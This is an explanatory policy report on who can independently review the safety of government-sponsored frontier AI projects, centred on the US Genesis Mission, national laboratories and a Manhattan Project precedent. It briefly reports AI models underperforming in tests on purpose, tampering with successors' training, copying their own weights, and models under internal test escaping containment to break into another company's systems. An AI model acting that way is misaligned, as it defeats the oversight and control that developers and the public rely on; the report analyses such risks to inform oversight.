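# Safety review of government-sponsored frontier AI projects

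## What counts as a government-sponsored frontier AI project

A frontier AI project builds or uses one of the most capable AI systems. It is government-sponsored if a state pays for the research, buys the product or runs the work itself. Private companies lead AI development today, but public money and public laboratories play a growing part, and some people in Washington want the United States to run a single national project. In all these arrangements, the government body sponsoring the project wants it to succeed, which raises the question of who reviews its dangers.

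Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers train such a model on thousands of chips, which process an enormous body of text and practice tasks and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file and has the chips to run it has the model.

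### Why the danger begins before release

Most product-safety rules take effect when a product reaches the market. This suits frontier AI poorly because developers use new models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, and that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. During such a period, the strongest model in existence may be one that almost nobody outside its developer has examined.

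Three kinds of harm can occur in that time. The first is theft. An employee, perhaps working for a foreign government, could copy the weights, and whoever receives them could train the safeguards away. The second is misuse by insiders, who sometimes have access to "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the filters that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. The third is loss of control, in which the model acts against its developers' wishes. Delaney and colleagues describe models that deliberately underperform in tests or tamper with the training of their successors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a sufficiently powerful model could copy its own weights to outside machines even during training.

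Only some of this is still conjecture. In July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), models under internal test at OpenAI, one of them unreleased, escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. The following month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability, and reported a two-week pause in part of its training. Its November guide, *Managing frontier AI risk*, accordingly treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections.

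Outsiders see little of the first two stages. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concludes that internal deployments face limited external oversight, even though California, New York and the EU now ask for some reporting on them. The problem is greater for government projects. A company normally wants to sell its model eventually, and the launch brings customers, journalists and independent testers. A state may never launch a model it builds for its own use, in which case a review that waits for release would never take place.

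### Funder, customer, operator

"Sponsorship" covers three roles, and the difference between them is mostly a difference in who can halt a training run.

A state can act as a funder, paying for research that others carry out. The main American example is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an effort led by the Energy Department to double scientific productivity within a decade using AI. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. A funder can attach conditions to its grants and decline to renew them.

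A state can act as a customer and buy a model that a company has already trained or would train anyway. The Pentagon took this role in July 2025, when it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A customer can refuse a product or bargain over its terms of use, but the seller decides what to train and when.

Finally, a state can be an operator, which owns or directs the development itself. The United States has no such project for frontier AI, but in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses the most far-reaching version, in which the US government brings all AGI development into one project under its direct control.

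When a government is only a funder or customer, someone else runs the computers, and the government can in principle judge the work from outside. When the government is the operator, the official who wants the model and the official who could stop it may answer to the same superior. Moving the work into government might well improve security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of misuse as low in a US national project and high under today's light-touch regulation of private firms, but it rates the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. Still, there is no obvious reason why government ownership would make a model easier to control.

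Real programmes combine these roles. Genesis is mostly a funder, but some of the projects it funds are led by the Energy Department's own national laboratories. These laboratories lead 87 of its first 278 projects and universities lead 168, according to TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026). The department also plans a shared platform to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, which would make it an operator too.

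Companies also contribute resources to the government. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. The total is about eight times the $293 million that the department offered research teams in its main funding call, although credits valued at a vendor's own prices are not equivalent to cash. A department that depends on gifts from AI companies is in an awkward position if it must also judge the safety of their models.

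### National laboratories and classification

The US Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, the government owns the land, buildings and computers, but the scientists work for Triad National Security, a company that the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research organisation Battelle set up to run the laboratory. The department sets the laboratory's missions, pays almost all of its budget, grades its performance and decides whether the contractor keeps the job.

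This arrangement gives the laboratories some freedom from civil-service rules and considerable scientific talent. They have the expertise to examine a frontier model, and three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have decades of experience with nuclear-weapons secrets. But the Energy Department owns the laboratories, so they would not be outsiders if they examined one of its projects.

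Those secrets depend on classification, the system by which the government restricts information whose disclosure would harm national security. The three American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. To read a classified document, a person needs a security clearance at the right level, and the holder of the information must decide that the person has a "need to know". Nuclear-weapons information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and is secret as soon as it exists, without an official having to classify it.

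A classified computer network has no direct connection to the public internet, which makes it harder for a thief to steal an AI model's weights and for a misbehaving model to reach other people's machines. Most commercial test environments can't match that protection. But classification also reduces the number of people who can check the work. University researchers need a clearance to test the model, and those who have one can't publish what they find. The agency that runs a secret project also decides who has a need to know, which gives it a large say in who can criticise the project.

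### Hard cases

When a project is a borderline case for these categories, it helps to ask who controls the training and who could stop the project.

The first case is a company's model running on a government laboratory's supercomputer. In August 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency in charge of nuclear weapons, deployed OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos machine that it had moved to a classified network earlier that year. NNSA (2025) listed plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats among the research topics. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the agreement, under which the company works with Microsoft to install the model and researchers from all three weapons laboratories share it.

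OpenAI controlled the training and finished it before the model arrived in New Mexico. The laboratory and NNSA control the model's use, and they can switch off the machine because it is theirs. OpenAI could decline to supply the next model, but NNSA's announcement does not address whether it could also withdraw the copy already on Venado. The government is therefore a customer, but an unusually self-sufficient one, because the model runs where OpenAI can't routinely monitor its use. If the laboratory trained the model further on classified data, the government would no longer be only a customer. It would control part of the development, and OpenAI's own safety tests would describe an earlier version of the model.

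A second borderline case is a developer that earns most of its income from defence and intelligence agencies but trains its own models, owns its chips and chooses its own research. Its managers would control the training, and they or its board could stop it. An agency could threaten to take its business elsewhere, which might be enough to stop training in practice. But an agency that had built its operations around the developer's model might be unwilling to make that threat, because a halt would hurt it almost as much as the developer. Similar arrangements existed before AI. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, already saw the growing reliance on contractors and quasi-public bodies as a reason to take the problem of government self-regulation more seriously.

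Such a firm remains a private developer with a powerful customer until the state can order or forbid its next training run. The Defense Production Act may offer a legal route to that control, since it lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires and control the distribution of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use these powers to buy up the necessary computing capacity and so shut down frontier training everywhere else, without formally nationalising any company. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts. If it did, the government would become the project's operator rather than its customer, even though the staff and buildings would be the same.

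The last case is a government-funded model for a single scientific field. In October 2026 the Energy Department chose a team led by the University of California San Diego to enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold and train models on it, with the goal of developing hardier crops and useful microbes. Another team, at the University of Washington, will build tools that design working enzymes. The university teams control the training and could stop it. The department could also stop it by withholding money.

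The awards fund science rather than frontier AI, although the department describes them as advancing "Super Intelligence". A model that only predicts RNA structures is not general-purpose, and the twelve projects share $159 million, about $13 million each, which probably wouldn't pay for one frontier training run. The projects may still need a safety review of their own, since software that can design a useful enzyme might help somebody design a harmful protein. And if a team builds its tool on a general model from one of the consortium's companies, the project does involve a frontier system, whose training the company controls.

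### When the government is the one to be regulated

A government regulates companies from the outside. It can fine a firm, take away its licence or close it, and the firm weighs those threats against the cost of obeying. Much of this does not work when the offender is another part of government. In *Can the government regulate itself?*, a 1977 essay in the National Affairs archive, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal wrote that public bodies increasingly have to change the behaviour of other public bodies. Koppell summarises their answer to the title's question as no.

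Outside AI, Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, compared American public facilities with similar private ones under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely to break the clean-air rules and 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations. When regulators caught them, they were 20% less likely to pay a fine. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones, but those that broke the rules were only 3% less likely to face formal enforcement.

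When a regulator fines a public agency, the public it is supposed to protect pays the fine. A private firm can often pass the cost of compliance to its customers, whereas an agency has to win political support for higher charges or a bigger budget. Regulators can also seldom make a believable threat to close an agency; Teodoro and Konisky remark that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business. In the longer journal version, *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) argue that the outcome depends less on the regulator's penalties than on politics: how politically difficult it is for an agency to comply, whether it can appeal to someone above the regulator, and how much political harm the regulator suffers for punishing a fellow agency.

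Those percentages can't be assumed to apply to a secret AI programme, because waterworks and hospitals are numerous and fairly open to inspection. The reasoning behind them applies better, since a national AGI project would have very powerful political allies and a regulator's fines would have little effect on it.

In the United States, state governments also generally can't regulate federal operations unless Congress clearly consents. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky could not require federal installations, including a uranium enrichment plant that the Energy Department later took over, to obtain its air-pollution permits. Congress changed this rule the following year by amending the Clean Air Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws that require frontier developers to publish plans for managing the risks of internal use. A company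 that trains a frontier model in California must publish such a plan, but a federal agency that trained one there would probably be exempt unless Congress decided otherwise.

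## What an independent safety review is

A safety review is an evidence-based judgment, made before a risky step, about whether the step may go ahead and on what conditions. It has four parts: a question about harm, relevant evidence, a judge who answers the question, and a consequence if the judge says no.

Suppose a national laboratory has trained a model on classified data and now wants it to direct the robots in a biology laboratory. The question is whether the model, or a person misusing it, could produce a dangerous organism or reach computers outside the building. Staff could use test results, the design of the network and records of how earlier models behaved to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One official or a panel could then judge the case. Their decision is binding if a refusal keeps the robots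 disconnected until the laboratory fixes the problem, and only advisory if the laboratory may connect them anyway.

The burden of proof also matters. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national AGI project pass formal checkpoints, with its staff presenting a safety case at each one before the next stage begins. Without such a rule, work continues until a critic shows that it is dangerous, and critics usually have less information than the project's staff.

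### What a safety review is not

Government projects already face plenty of scrutiny, but most of it answers other questions.

Capability testing measures what a model can do. Testers might find that the laboratory's model designs proteins better than most specialists, but they couldn't tell from that score whether the model should control robots, and they could easily miss that a technician had left it an administrator's password. Testing can also be risky itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing them internally.

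Security vetting establishes whether people can be trusted with secrets, but engineers who all hold Top Secret clearances could still fail to notice that the model was underperforming on purpose.

In a legal review, lawyers check a plan against statutes, contracts and treaties. If no law limits what an AI model may do with laboratory robots, the lawyers could approve a plan that biologists would reject.

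Financial auditors trace spending, so they would notice if the laboratory had spent its containment budget on something else. But they could give a clean opinion to a project that bought the right equipment and installed it badly.

Progress reports are perhaps the most misleading substitute for an independent safety review, because skipping safety work can make a team look better in them. For example, if a team skips its last containment test to meet a deadline, its sponsor reads that the milestone was reached on time.

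All five can supply evidence for a safety review, and an auditor may well come across the skipped test. But someone still has to decide whether the harm is acceptable and be able to act on that decision.

### The four tests of a reviewer

A reviewer needs independence, access, competence and authority to check a sponsor.

Access means that the reviewer can examine the model and records and question staff early enough that a halt could still prevent harm. In a secret project, the reviewer needs security clearances and a "need to know", both of which the project's own agency controls. Competence means that the reviewer has the skill, staff and computing power to check the sponsor's evidence independently.

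A reviewer has authority if its refusal stops the work, or if someone who can stop the work must act on that refusal. Procedural rules can remove this authority without making that obvious. For example, if a project may proceed unless the reviewer objects within 30 days, the sponsor can submit ten thousand pages on the first day, and the deadline will pass before the reviewer can finish reading them.

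Independence means that the sponsor does not control the reviewer, which it could do in at least five ways. A sponsor that chooses the reviewers can pick people who already agree with it and never need to pressure them. If it also controls the budget, reviewers who deliver an unwelcome finding may lose the money for next year's tests. The power to remove reviewers can influence them even if the sponsor never uses it. The sponsor can also narrow the question through its instructions, so that a panel told to study the theft of weights never examines loss of control. Finally, if only the sponsor receives the report, it can ignore the findings and keep them secret. Inspectors general, who audit and investigate agencies from inside, have some protection against this because they report to Congress as well as to the agency's head.

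A body can do well on one test and fail another:

- A university panel with private funding and excellent researchers has no clearances. It is independent and competent, but it can't see the model.
- A retired judge has full clearance, a protected term and the power to order a halt, but only two lawyers for staff. The judge has no means of telling a good safety case from a bad one.
- A project's own safety team knows the model better than anyone. The project director hires its members, sets their budget and can overrule them.
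- An outside inspectorate sees everything and employs first-rate engineers, but the project may carry on whatever they conclude. It lacks authority.

The tests also conflict with each other, because the people who best understand a secret system have usually worked on it, and many hope to do so again.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

A safety question from the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, shows how much a reviewer can do with access and competence alone. In 1942, at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the Los Alamos laboratory's official account, records that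 Teller's first rough calculation ignored the energy that hot matter loses as radiation, which made the light elements in the Earth's crust appear likely to ignite.

Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, checked the physics. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly persuading Teller and Oppenheimer. At Los Alamos, Teller then assigned Emil Konopinski to work through the problem in detail.

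Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946 as a classified report, LA-602. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain its method. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments fly off and heat the gas around them. Some of that energy passes to electrons, which emit X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and divided one by the other:

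safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The reaction can sustain itself only if this number is below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists estimated the chance of fusion from the size of the nuclei, which gave an overestimate. They also assumed that each fusion released as much energy as the most energetic likely reaction.

Even so, energy losses always exceeded gains. Hawkins and colleagues give losses 60 times as large as gains at three million electron volts, or roughly 35 billion degrees. That was about a hundred times the calculated starting temperature of a hydrogen bomb, and even further above that of an atomic bomb. The margin narrowed as the assumed temperature rose. In the abstract of LA-602, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reproduces, the physicists call this the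 "only disquieting feature" and put the lowest ratio at about 1.6, near ten million electron volts. No bomb then under consideration could have produced that temperature in the air.

The physics was sound but rested on theory. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer had agreed they needed more experiments to rule out a runaway reaction. Yet the project tested its first bomb, at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945, before anyone had measured the key reaction. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured it in the early 1950s and found fusion less likely than Teller's group had assumed. One of them, Alexander Zucker, remembered that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the numbers.

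#### The "three in a million" figure

Many retellings give the odds of catastrophe as three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. By her account, Compton would have called off the test if the chance had been greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is a different number.)

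Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that LA-602 contains no such probability, nor anything from which one could be derived. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Kent still thinks that Compton probably gave the figure, because Compton never corrected it.

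Compton was the closest thing the Manhattan Project had to a judge. According to Salisbury CND (2025), a British disarmament group quoting the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, Compton had decided that without a firm finding of safety the bombs "must never be made", so a negative answer had a clear consequence. But Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations, or Konopinski's better ones, and that the worry about igniting the atmosphere stayed in Compton's mind for years. Compton seems not to have examined the evidence that his condition had been met.

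#### Getting the right answer without an outside judge

Everyone who raised the question of ignition, did the calculations or made the decisions worked for the project. Time reported that Bethe assured the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition was extremely unlikely, but by then the United States had already used the bombs. In a public article, Bethe (1946) called existing bombs safe "by enormous margins" but insisted on a detailed examination before anyone tested an improved design. He did not propose that anyone outside the weapons programme carry it out.

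By the four tests, the reviewers had complete access and were as competent as anyone alive, but they had no independence, and their authority depended on persuading Oppenheimer and Compton. They still got the right answer, which is evidence for internal review. It helped that they could argue freely, that they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and that a mistake would have killed them too.

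The ignition calculation is weaker evidence about what such a group does when the answer is unwelcome. It came out in the project's favour, so nobody had to tell the army to abandon its bomb during the war. Competent insiders also made technical mistakes. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that the American programme spent two years without realising that a uranium bomb relying on slow neutrons would fizzle, until the separate British programme pointed out the problem and its solution. In March 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield four to six megatons, and it yielded about fourteen, according to press reports cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. Neither mistake concerned ignition, but the same kind of expert that had ruled out ignition made both.

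Around 2000, Brookhaven, one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, was preparing to run a new particle collider. Some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into strange matter. Brookhaven relied on an analysis by Busza and colleagues, who gave strong theoretical reasons to dismiss this danger. They also used the fact that cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon to calculate upper limits on the risk. The first version of their paper described limits of roughly 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

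Kent objected that this was no comfort when everyone on Earth could die. An upper limit on a risk leaves open that the true risk is far smaller. But even another group's much tighter limit, 2 in 100 million, allows for 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassurances after Kent's criticism. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation based on the corrected analysis.

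Kent was independent, could follow the physics and had access to the argument because it was public. He had no authority, so he changed the paper but not the decision. The episode also shows that technical knowledge is only part of competence. Particle physicists can estimate the chance of a disaster, but deciding how much risk to accept for an experiment isn't a question of physics. Kent proposed agreeing on acceptable risk limits in advance and bringing in experts with no stake in the experiment. A secret AI project would have difficulty bringing in such experts.

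### The sceptical argument

Some of these difficulties are specific to physics in the 1940s, but a more general argument suggests that no existing American body could check a government's own frontier AI project. It has four premises:

1. A sponsor has a stake in continuing its project.
2. A reviewer who answers to the sponsor's head is exposed to that stake.
3. The federal bodies with both access and technical skill answer to the president.
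4. The bodies that do not answer to the president lack access, skill or the power to stop work.

In a national project, the president heads the sponsor. The first three premises therefore count against every body that could understand the model, and the fourth counts against the rest. If the premises hold, no existing body is sufficient alone, but each premise can be challenged.

Sponsors want their projects to succeed, but they are also harmed when they fail. A president whose secret model escaped would face a disaster and probably the end of the programme. On this view, the sponsor has good reason to want an honest review, as the bomb's designers did.

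But burning the atmosphere would have been an unusual accident, because nobody could have gained by risking it. The harm from most AI hazards is more spread out. If a foreign government steals a model and uses it years later, the officials who skimped on security may have left office. A sponsor that believes it is in a race will also weigh the danger of continuing against the danger of a rival getting there first. A sponsor's stake can therefore make it more cautious or less, depending on the hazard.

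A reviewer can be exposed to pressure without giving in to it. Engineers have professional reputations to protect, and a superior who fires an engineer for reporting a hazard risks having that engineer testify about it. Evidence from publicly owned facilities is mixed. Regulators were noticeably more lenient with public power plants and hospitals than with private ones, but barely more lenient with public water systems.

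**Who answers to the president.** Three federal bodies that could review a frontier AI project all answer to the president, but through long and separate chains of command. CAISI, which tests frontier models, is part of the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, and the national laboratories belong to the Energy Department. A Commerce Department tester has little to lose if an Energy Department project runs late, and most laboratory scientists work for contractors rather than the government. Review by a rival department might therefore work well for a project that only one department cares about. It looks less promising when the White House is committed to the project, as it is to the Genesis Mission, because one instruction from the president could reach every reviewer.

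Congress, the courts and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, do not take orders from the president. Congress can make up for a lack of expertise by hiring experts with security clearances, and a judge can appoint specialists to explain the evidence. Congress can also refuse to fund a project, and a judge can order an agency to stop. Congress has created special boards for nuclear safety, so it could presumably create one for AI.

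The main problem with this reply is timing. Budgets and lawsuits take months or years, while a model could become dangerous between two committee hearings. If only people inside the project know about a problem, a body that brings in experts only after a warning may never learn of it. The claim is also about the bodies that exist now, so it isn't refuted by a board that Congress has yet to create.

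No single body is enough, but a country could combine several that make up for each other's gaps. A tester with access could find a hazard, an inspector general could report it to Congress, and Congress could cut off the project's funding.

How much this helps depends on whether the checks rely on each other. Suppose three bodies form a chain that works only if each does its part, and each does so 80% of the time. The chain then works about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If three bodies can instead each discover the danger and stop the project alone, and each succeeds only half the time, the danger gets past all three one time in eight. Together they stop it 87.5% of the time, more often than the chain does, even though each body is less reliable.

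Both calculations hold only if the failures are unrelated. If one decision to restrict access shuts out the tester, the inspector general and the congressional committee together, the three checks give little more protection than one. A defender of the present system would therefore need to show that at least some of its checks could still discover a danger and halt the work after the president had told the others to stop.

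## The Genesis Mission: who reviews its risks

The Genesis Mission is the American programme that most resembles a national AI project, although its stated purpose is science. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), as the order is titled, compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Energy Department (DOE) leads the mission, so anyone who reviews it from inside the department works for the sponsor.

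### What the order created

The mission's shared platform, the American Science and Security Platform, is to offer researchers AI tools that run on the department's supercomputers and secure cloud services. Some are scientific foundation models. These learn from a field's data, such as genome sequences or measurements of materials, and researchers then adapt them to particular problems. Others are AI agents, programs that take a series of actions towards a goal. The agents would explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate parts of the research.

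The platform also includes physical equipment for "autonomous" experiments and manufacturing. In an automated laboratory, robots mix chemicals or grow microbes, and instruments measure what happens. Software then chooses the next experiment, and scientists may not see the results until the next morning.

The energy secretary builds and runs the platform, and may put a senior political appointee in charge of daily operations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. The mission's director is Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science. Writing for the Institute for Law and AI, Sokhansanj and Arnold note in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (2025) that Gil also oversees the national laboratories. The official responsible for the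 mission's success therefore supervises many of the people who might object to part of it.

Much of the work, such as simulating particle physics or designing microchips for extreme cold, is not frontier AI, but the participating companies bring in general-purpose models. By the summer of 2026 at least 24 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that studies science policy. The department has also announced plans for a public-private consortium to develop "self-improving AI models for science and engineering", as a 2025 law directs (Department of Energy, 2025). "Self-improving" could mean only that a model retrains itself on new experimental data, but a safety review would still go out of date as the model changed.

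### Size and money

The Energy Department's own rules no longer cover everyone involved in the Genesis Mission. The agencies that joined in July include the Pentagon and the health department, FedScoop reported. By the mission's first anniversary, its 297 projects involved 369 institutions, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Its list of national science challenges had grown from 26 to 33. The department counted 20 participating federal agencies. A day earlier, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) had put the number at around 15. The agencies had committed more than $5 billion, Wilkinson reported, and company pledges had reached $2.5 billion.

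Future funding is less certain. The White House requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the department, which would support Genesis, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November 2026 would instead allow about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices. Congress has not agreed on a 2027 budget, so the department is spending at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission "cannot be successful" at the scale he wants unless Congress adopts it as its own.

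This gives Congress considerable influence, but most of the advice it receives is about results. IFP recommends that Congress demand measurable goals and regular progress reports before it approves more funding. This would help taxpayers, but progress reports would not replace a safety review.

### The order's safeguards, clause by clause

The order does contain safeguards, and it makes the energy secretary responsible for all of them.

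| Clause | Duty | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3(b) | Run the platform under the rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity | Could secrets leak, or intruders get in? |
| 3(d) | Plan how to add outside datasets, with "risk-based" cybersecurity | Can the platform take in these data securely? |
| 3(e) | Survey robotic laboratories and the standards they need | What can the laboratories do, and how should they run? |
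| 5(c)(iii) | Set strict data and cybersecurity rules for outside partners | Will partners protect what they receive? |
| 5(c)(iv) | Vet users and collaborators | Can this person be trusted? |
| 6 | Report to the president every year | Is the mission making progress? |

None of these is a safety review of an AI system. Vetting comes closest in form, because someone examines evidence about a possible harm and can refuse access, but the evidence is about a person rather than a model.

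The security clauses make theft and insider misuse of a model less likely, but they do not address loss of control. The order treats AI agents as tools to supply to scientists and sets no test that an agent must pass before it directs an experiment.

Clause 3(e) leaves the most room for AI safety. It gave the secretary 240 days, until late July 2026, to survey robotic laboratories and the "technical and operational standards needed" for AI-directed work. Those standards could include a rule that robots reject any organism outside an approved list, or they could deal with matters such as file formats. The order leaves the choice to the secretary and does not require publication.

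The yearly report covers the platform's status, the integration of the laboratories, user engagement, research results, partnerships and any extra legal powers the mission needs, but the listed topics do not include accidents or near misses. The report goes to the president through the science adviser and the White House budget director, and the order does not require that Congress receive a copy.

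The order also gives nobody the specific job of stopping work because of AI risk. The secretary runs the platform and could shut it down, and the president could order the secretary to do so, but both are sponsors of the mission. However, presidents rarely write engineering rules into executive orders, and this order leaves existing law in force. If the mission has a safety reviewer, that role would be set out in the department's ordinary rules.

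### Review inside the department

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) contains the most relevant rule, though it was not written for Genesis. Issued in April 2025, it set minimum precautions for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Its examples include safety functions in critical infrastructure and the transport of chemical agents.

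According to the National Law Review, an agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it. The agency must also provide human oversight and stop any use that falls short of the minimum requirements.

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy issued that December, requires the department's chief AI officer to give final approval before anyone deploys a high-impact generative AI system. The requirement took effect on 2 April 2026. The officer can also waive particular federal requirements, but must report each waiver to the White House budget office and publish a redacted summary.

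One official, the chief AI officer, has the authority on paper to refuse, but is not independent. The secretary chooses the officer, whose duties include promoting AI as well as governing it. In its memorandum, the budget office tells each agency to pick an officer who will "champion" the agency's AI goals.

The officer also depends on other people to report risky systems. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), the people responsible for each system fill in a working group's checklist for identifying high-impact uses, and the department checks the reports it receives. The working group is under an AI Governance Board. The deputy secretary chairs the board, which must meet at least once a year. Only federal employees can be board members, and outside experts may advise but not take part in decisions. The board's tasks include letting officials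 "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risks, which is sensible for a chatbot that drafts letters but worrying for a robotic laboratory.

#### Who falls outside the rules

The December policy does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. It also generally exempts research, except research that develops particular AI applications for the nation's use, and it names the Genesis Mission as an example of this exception. A team building an AI agent for Genesis therefore seems to fall under the policy, but a biologist on the same project who only uses a commercial model to plan experiments may not.

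Another difficulty is that contractors run nearly all the national laboratories. The budget office's memorandum uses an older legal definition of "agency" that excludes government-owned facilities run by contractors, but it also covers AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf, which might include AI at the laboratories. The department's policy applies to its own staff at laboratory sites, but leaves contractors' use of generative AI under existing orders and directives. A laboratory could therefore reasonably argue that it doesn't have to wait for the chief AI officer.

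Universities lead more of the early projects than the laboratories, and the policy normally does not apply to recipients of the department's financial assistance. Grantable's *The Genesis Mission* reproduces the opening of a 2026 funding call that offers $500,000 to $5 million to teams that speed up research with new AI models. Any AI safeguards on university-led projects would have to come from the terms of the award or from the university.

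The laboratories have other safety systems. Under the department's approach, called integrated safety management, contractors define a task, analyse its hazards, put controls in place, work within them and learn from the results. Laboratories that work with dangerous biological agents have biosafety committees. The department's Office of Enterprise Assessments inspects safety and security at the sites. It is separate from the offices that run the programmes, though it also answers to the secretary. These systems predate frontier AI, but a laboratory could add an AI model to its list of hazards without a new law.

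### Connecting a frontier model to a robotic laboratory

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington state, is partnering with the company Ginkgo Bioworks to build an automated laboratory for microbes that live without oxygen. Suppose the operators of a similar laboratory want to connect a company's frontier model to its robots. The model would run on the company's servers, design experiments and send instructions to the robots, which would carry them out overnight. The approvals below follow from the rules, not from a real case.

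The laboratory's contractor and the company would first sign a research agreement, probably with approval from the department's local office. Lawyers would examine who owns any discoveries, which data the company can keep and whether export controls apply. They would have no particular reason to examine the risks of using the model to work with microbes.

Next, a security official would decide whether to authorise the connection. For a commercial cloud service, the evidence would include a security certification from FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets such services. The official would want to know whether hackers could reach the robots through the model, and might restrict which other machines the model could contact. That restriction would also help if the model misbehaved. But a model that passed every cybersecurity check could still design a dangerous experiment.

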